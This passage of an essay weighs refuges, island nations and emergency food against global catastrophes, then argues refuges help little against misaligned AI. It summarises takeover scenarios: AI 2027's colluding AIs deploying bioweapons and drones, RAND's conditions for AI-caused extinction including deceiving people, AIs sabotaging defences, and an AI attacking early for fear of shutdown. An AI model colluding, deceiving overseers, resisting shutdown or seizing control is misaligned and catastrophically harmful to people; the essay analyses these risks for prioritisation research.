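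The same cold would affect all the groups, so their chances of survival would not be fully independent. As Rodriguez acknowledged, the calculation therefore understates the chance that everyone dies. A refuge would be especially useful if its stored food protected it from a failure that struck all the other groups at once.

Her conclusions are tentative because she spent only about an hour on each of several questions about this scenario and left out later catastrophes and centuries of stagnation. The analysis therefore supports Beckstead's view of extinction more than his view of recovery. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not at between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors, well below the number Beckstead had in mind.

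### Hunter-gatherers in the refuge

Hanson thought that a small group could matter if it had the right skills. A hundred people cannot run an industrial society and may not manage a farming one. They would have to hunt and gather until there were enough of them to farm, then farm until there were enough for industry. Modern machines would soon break, and most books would describe things nobody could use. He therefore suggested stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful.

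This has some historical support. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 members slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. She was more hopeful about books than Hanson was, because she found nearly all the information such expeditions had lacked in one survival handbook. But survivors would still have to learn the techniques during a famine, which is harder than looking them up.

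Beckstead objected that if many people outside refuges survive, many hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers among the isolated peoples probably will too. He also objected that even a small surviving fraction of everyone else would include farmers, hunters, survivalists and people who live off the grid. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers. If they died at the same rate as everybody else, 100,000 to 200,000 would remain among the 800,000 survivors, which is at least a thousand for each resident of the refuge.

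Beckstead acknowledged that, without large food reserves, isolated peoples might not survive a collapse that came with a famine. He also doubted that they would rebuild industry, but the same doubt applies to Hanson's refuge, since Hanson would fill it with people who have similar skills.

Beckstead did grant that a refuge could help with coordination. After a terrible pandemic, its residents would already be together and might be the only organised group with skills, food and tools in one place, while other survivors might be scattered and slow to cooperate. Rodriguez calculated that if the 800,000 survivors lived in evenly spread bands of ten, a band would typically have to cross an area the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. She expected many to find each other within a generation, though fear of disease might keep them apart for years.

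### Submarines, islands and nations

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, were more optimistic than Beckstead. Their "gold standard" was a surface-independent refuge underground, under water or in space, which would protect its residents from both the catastrophe and hostile survivors. Stockpiled food would take up much of the space, so they also considered growing plants and making food chemically. Chemical production takes less energy, but the food may taste worse. An underground refuge would also have to get rid of its own heat, perhaps into groundwater or ice. These designs improve the residents' odds of survival and offer the secrecy that Beckstead thought might matter in a famine, but they don't address his doubt that recovery would depend on the residents.

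Two years later, Turchin and Green replied to him directly in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*. They proposed turning old nuclear submarines into refuges. Removing the missiles from an Ohio-class submarine would make room for 1,416 tonnes of supplies, enough for its crew of 155 to live for five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. They thought a submarine could also last about five years at most without an overhaul in port.

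They used asteroids to dispute Beckstead's claim that few catastrophes are the right size for a refuge to help. Asteroids 10 kilometres wide are about 30 times rarer than those 1 kilometre wide, and asteroids 100 kilometres wide are 30 times rarer again. If submarines help only with the middle size, about 97 percent of impacts are too small to cause extinction, 3 percent are survivable in a submarine, and 0.1 percent would kill even the people in submarines. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* argued more generally that refuges are more likely to be useful because the probability of a catastrophe falls quickly with its size.

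This shows only that overkill is rare compared with the catastrophes a refuge can handle, which are themselves rare for the same reason. Turchin and Green put the chance of a large impact in the next century at less than 0.01 percent. They also conceded that in the most plausible catastrophes, more people would survive on land than in submarines. They estimated that islands would probably help in less than 1 percent of catastrophes. Kerguelen, one of their favourite candidates, is a remote archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with a research station, about 45 people and 3,000 sheep. It has no large trees, so the survivors' descendants might never be able to build a ship and leave.

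Turchin and Green's better argument builds on the benefit Beckstead granted. After a collapse, looting the remains of the old civilization may be easier than making anything new, so people on the continents could lose their technical skills and form gangs. Turchin and Green suggested that a large island with universities, natural resources and a working defence could preserve those skills. They thought New Zealand might maintain at least mid-twentieth-century technology and repopulate the Earth within several centuries.

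New Zealand, however, is hardly a refuge in Beckstead's sense. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people. Their follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, scored Australia highest at 0.71 out of 1, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams extended the idea to places with land borders and, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), counted China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of Covid-19.

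This research suggests that a whole country can count as a refuge. A catastrophe that leaves Australia functioning is an underkill scenario in Beckstead's terms. The case for preparing island nations may well be good, but that case makes purpose-built refuges look less necessary.

### Food without farms

Beckstead thought that testing ways to scale up food production quickly, like conventional biosecurity, would do more good than refuges. He did not argue for this in detail, but later research has supplied part of the argument. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines "resilient foods", which people could still produce when sunlight is scarce. Adequate diets appear technically possible even in a nuclear winter if production expands fast enough, but without preparation people would starve.

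Richards considered a harsher case in which all crops die at once, nobody can fish and the United States has no foreign trade. The most promising food was bacteria that feed on natural gas, which companies already produce for animal feed. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16 percent of its annual gas production, 6 percent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. Growing the food under lamps would take almost seven times the country's electricity output. Richards thought the United States could probably build the factories before its stocks ran out, but with little time to spare if the crops died in September. If they died in December, after the harvest, stocks would last almost 70 months. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

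These results assume that the disaster leaves industry intact and does not otherwise harm the population, so they apply much better to a crop disease than to a nuclear war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and trade far from any explosion. Richards chose the United States because it is among the countries best able to cope.

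A study of New Zealand's food supply found that, at current production, frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone there after a nuclear war. The country would have to grow more of them, grow crops in greenhouses or its warmest regions, or keep producing meat and milk from animals that eat hardy grass. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents and found no place that is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia did best, but it would still need trade. They treat their country results as illustrative because these depend partly on how often the literature mentions each country.

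Beckstead's preference has held up well for famines that leave industry working. New food sources could feed hundreds of millions of people, who would then have less reason to fight over grain. The evidence is weaker for the collapses most likely to end in extinction, because the survivors might have no gas supply, power grid or trade. They would depend on stored food, fishing and whatever land was still warm enough to farm. An organised group with seeds, tools and practice could improve their chances.

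## Misaligned AI and the choice of risks to work on

Beckstead wrote only two sentences about AI. He grouped "runaway AI" with alien invasion as very powerful hostile forces that would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Runaway AI is now usually called misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The concern here is a system powerful enough to take control from humans. Beckstead's conclusion is probably right, but he did not give the reasoning behind it.

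### Why a refuge fails against an opponent

Unlike fallout, cold or bacteria, an AI that aims to leave no survivors can search for people. A working refuge gives off heat and draws in air, and the people who built and supplied it probably kept records, so it is much harder to hide from a capable AI than from hungry neighbours.

A misaligned AI would also have plenty of time to search. If, for illustration, it had a 5 percent chance of finding a refuge in any one year, the refuge would have a 21 percent chance of staying hidden for 30 years and a 0.6 percent chance for a century. The AI could also wait for the food to run out, since even Jebari's refuge would hold provisions for only a few decades.

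After most pandemics or famines, the danger eventually passes and the residents of a refuge can come out. After a takeover, a misaligned AI would still control the planet, possibly forever, and might be using the land for its own purposes. Even with thicker walls, the residents could survive underground and still be unable to bring about a recovery, which is the last of Beckstead's three conditions.

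An AI might tolerate a few hundred people in a bunker, but then it would have little reason to hunt down isolated peoples either. If it ruined the surface as a side effect of its projects, a refuge that didn't depend on the surface might delay extinction, but nobody could rebuild an advanced civilization unless the AI allowed it.

Advocates of refuges mostly accept this. In *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, Zhang and Karpur (2022) hoped that refuges would reduce the risk from a wide range of "non-agentic" sources (dangers with no aims of their own). When a reader raised the possibility of automated weapons that seek out bunkers, someone replied that it might make sense to keep some refuges very secret, but not the first one.

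The Swedish project that later designed the filtered tents also used the word "non-agentic" when recruiting in 2022. Its organisers said that pathogens have no agency and are therefore easier to protect against than a malicious superintelligent AI. They admitted that the people who release a pathogen do have agency, but thought even an army would be unlikely to spend years or decades crossing the planet to make sure everyone was dead, which a misaligned AI might be willing to do.

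### *AI 2027* and Buterin's reply

A well-known description of such an attack is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a forecast written as a story with two endings. In the "race" ending, misaligned American and Chinese AIs make a deal and design a joint successor called Consensus-1. By then, AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before attacking people, because gathering more power makes success more certain.

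The attack comes in the middle of 2030, when Consensus-1 plants twelve biological weapons in large cities and they spread unnoticed. Once almost everyone is infected, it triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines". The AI then covers the Earth with data centres and laboratories, so people in a refuge that the drones missed would have nowhere to return to.

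The story illustrates Beckstead's claim but adds no evidence for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing a misaligned AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In November 2025, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the story's fast progress for the sake of argument but disputed its final step. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters, germicidal lamps and sensors. He guessed that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences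 by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

Buterin thought a 10- to 20-fold reduction in transmission would stop even measles. One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a tenfold reduction would be too small, though an 18-fold reduction would just about be enough. He also expected constant genetic sequencing of environmental samples to detect a weapon that spreads quietly.

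He did not predict a clean victory for humans. He thought that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already held a strong position. This depends on three assumptions:

- local authorities run their own physical security, and the AI does not control all of them
- the AI cannot hack every country's defences at once
- the AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence

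Buterin acknowledged that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, but he doubted that either could bring such a sudden victory.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that the real event might look more like a messy war, but still thought humanity's prospects would be grim, because a friendly AI six months behind the misaligned one would probably lose. In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that the defences would come from AI systems. If the best systems were all allied against humans, they could fail to produce the crucial defences or produce poor versions. Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He thought that a six-month lag might not matter much if building physical infrastructure takes years, and that an AI that held back good ideas would risk getting caught.

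A refuge would add little protection if Kokotajlo is right, because the drones would probably find it. It would also add little if Buterin is right, because filters and sensors in ordinary buildings would save many people outside, and recovery would not depend on the refuge. Nor would a refuge do much to strengthen deterrence, since an AI has little to fear from a hundred people in a sealed mine. Its one advantage over the defences Buterin described is that people could build it before any AI was able to sabotage the work, though they would still need a way to keep the drones out.

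### RAND's three scenarios

RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by considering whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change.

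They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The AI could not target everyone directly, and there are too few weapons to irradiate all usable farmland. A refuge would then face the food crisis that Beckstead had already considered, and who started the war would make little difference unless the AI was still hunting people afterwards.

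Climate change was more dangerous than they had expected. Carbon dioxide would not make all of Earth uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. The gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years, far longer than the supplies of any refuge that depends on stored food. In Beckstead's terms, this is lasting environmental damage.

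Pathogens are the case in which a refuge might matter. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but a misaligned AI would still have to infect or kill the communities that isolated themselves.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the full report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which the team said it "cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction. The team also noted that a less lethal pathogen might be enough if an attacker then struck the remaining population centres with nuclear weapons.

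According to Vermeer's team, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded or deceived people for long enough, and could keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement matters most to people in a refuge. RAND expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down. The attack might then stop before the AI had reached everybody.

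The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a non-profit group, disputed the whole approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI would not need to kill many people to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory wrote that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and "over any timespan".

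A commenter complained that the Observatory had given no concrete example of how the AI would do this. The reply was that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. It would also have "billions of years" to carry out its plan.

This objection weakens the case for refuges more than it weakens RAND's other conclusions. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to an AI that has to kill everyone before its power fails, but not to one that already runs the power stations. The comparison with the Netherlands in 1940 is imperfect, because the country regained its independence five years later with the help of powerful allies, which people in a refuge would not have.

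### Where a refuge could still help

A refuge is more useful if AI helps cause the catastrophe but does not hunt for survivors afterwards. The clearest example is a person who uses AI to make a pathogen. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that supposedly cannot be learned from written instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. RAND published another report on the danger in August 2026, with nine strategies for reducing it. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report treats AI-enabled biological weapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

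In this case, AI raises the probability of the catastrophe, and a refuge has the same strengths and weaknesses as in any other engineered pandemic. If AI tripled the risk and the other assumptions held, the rough estimate for a pandemic bunker would rise from 0.34 to about 1 basis point per billion dollars. AI might also help an attacker design a pathogen that reaches isolated peoples. A refuge would then matter only if its filters kept the pathogen out.

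A refuge could also help against an AI that is too weak to finish a takeover. Such an AI might kill most people and then lose its electricity, or lose the messy war that Kokotajlo described. The first possibility requires an odd mixture of abilities, with the AI able to kill nearly everyone but unable to keep its own computers running. It would have a strong reason to wait until robots could replace its human maintainers, as Consensus-1 does, so it would probably attack early only by mistake or because it feared being shut down.

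If such an attack failed, many people outside refuges might survive too, and a refuge would then help no more than it does after any other social collapse.

### Does this favour work on AI?

If refuges cannot help against misaligned AI, people worried about extinction have some reason to work on AI instead. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for 75 percent of all extinction risk and a refuge programme removes 10 percent of the rest. Total risk then falls by only 2.5 percent, and even perfect refuges could not reduce it by more than 25 percent.

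This does not settle the matter, because it leaves out both the cost of the refuges and the effect of the AI work. What counts is how much risk each dollar removes. Let *a* be AI's share of the total risk. Suppose that a billion dollars spent on refuges removes a fraction *r* of the non-AI risk, and that the same money spent on AI safety removes a fraction *s* of the AI risk. Refuges are the better use of the money if

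(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *s*

For refuges to be the better choice, *r* has to be more than three times *s* when AI is 75 percent of the risk, and more than nine times *s* when AI is 90 percent. Suppose the refuge programme in the example costs $20 billion and each billion removes the same amount of risk, so that *r* is 0.5 percent. With AI at 75 percent of the risk, AI safety work is better by a factor of six if a billion dollars of it removes 1 percent of the AI risk, but refuges are slightly better if it removes only 0.1 percent.

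Beckstead did not compare refuges with AI safety work. The alternatives he preferred to refuges include biosecurity, nuclear security, stocks for rebuilding and emergency food production. None of them is about AI, so his paper gives no reason to rank AI safety above or below refuges. It does give a reason to expect little from refuges against AI, but AI safety work might also achieve little.

The leader of the Swedish shelter project used that last possibility to defend refuges. He argued that shelters would quite certainly protect people from biological catastrophes at least, while nobody knows whether a particular approach to AI safety will work. A well-funded shelter project also depends less on other people's decisions than, for example, persuading governments to pass laws on AI. He thought the chances of building a shelter would be quite high if $10 billion were set aside for construction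 and operation.

He has a point about construction, but a finished shelter reduces extinction risk only if the right catastrophe happens and nobody outside can rebuild. A less certain project can also reduce risk more on average. A 5 percent chance of removing 10 basis points of risk removes half a basis point on average, five times as much as a guaranteed reduction of a tenth of a basis point. These numbers are invented too, but the choice between shelters and AI safety depends on quantities like these, and nobody has good estimates of them.

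The sceptic who made the bunker estimate called the reply about certainty a "fair point", but gave another reason to worry more about AI. If a pandemic killed every human, another intelligent species might eventually evolve and build its own civilization. A misaligned AI that had killed everyone would arguably still be there to prevent this.

He had worked out the chance of such a second start for an asteroid impact like the one 66 million years ago. He assumed that a species as capable as humans would take 66 million years to evolve on average, and that new extinction threats would arrive just as often. Half of the attempts would then fail, which doubles the average wait to 132 million years. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that no such species ever appears is

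e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.05%

If another civilization would almost always take humanity's place, and its members' lives would be just as valuable, a refuge would in the long run protect only about one two-thousandth of the future value that advocates use to justify its cost. That would weaken the case for refuges far more than anything Beckstead wrote. A refuge might still make the next civilization arrive many millions of years sooner.

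The calculation is poorly supported, however, because intelligence capable of building a civilization has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, and a single case is weak evidence about the average wait. If the average were a billion years, the chance that no successor ever appears would be 37 percent. Mirror bacteria that killed other animals as well as people could make the wait longer. People who care about the survival of humans in particular would not regard another species as a replacement, however soon it appeared.
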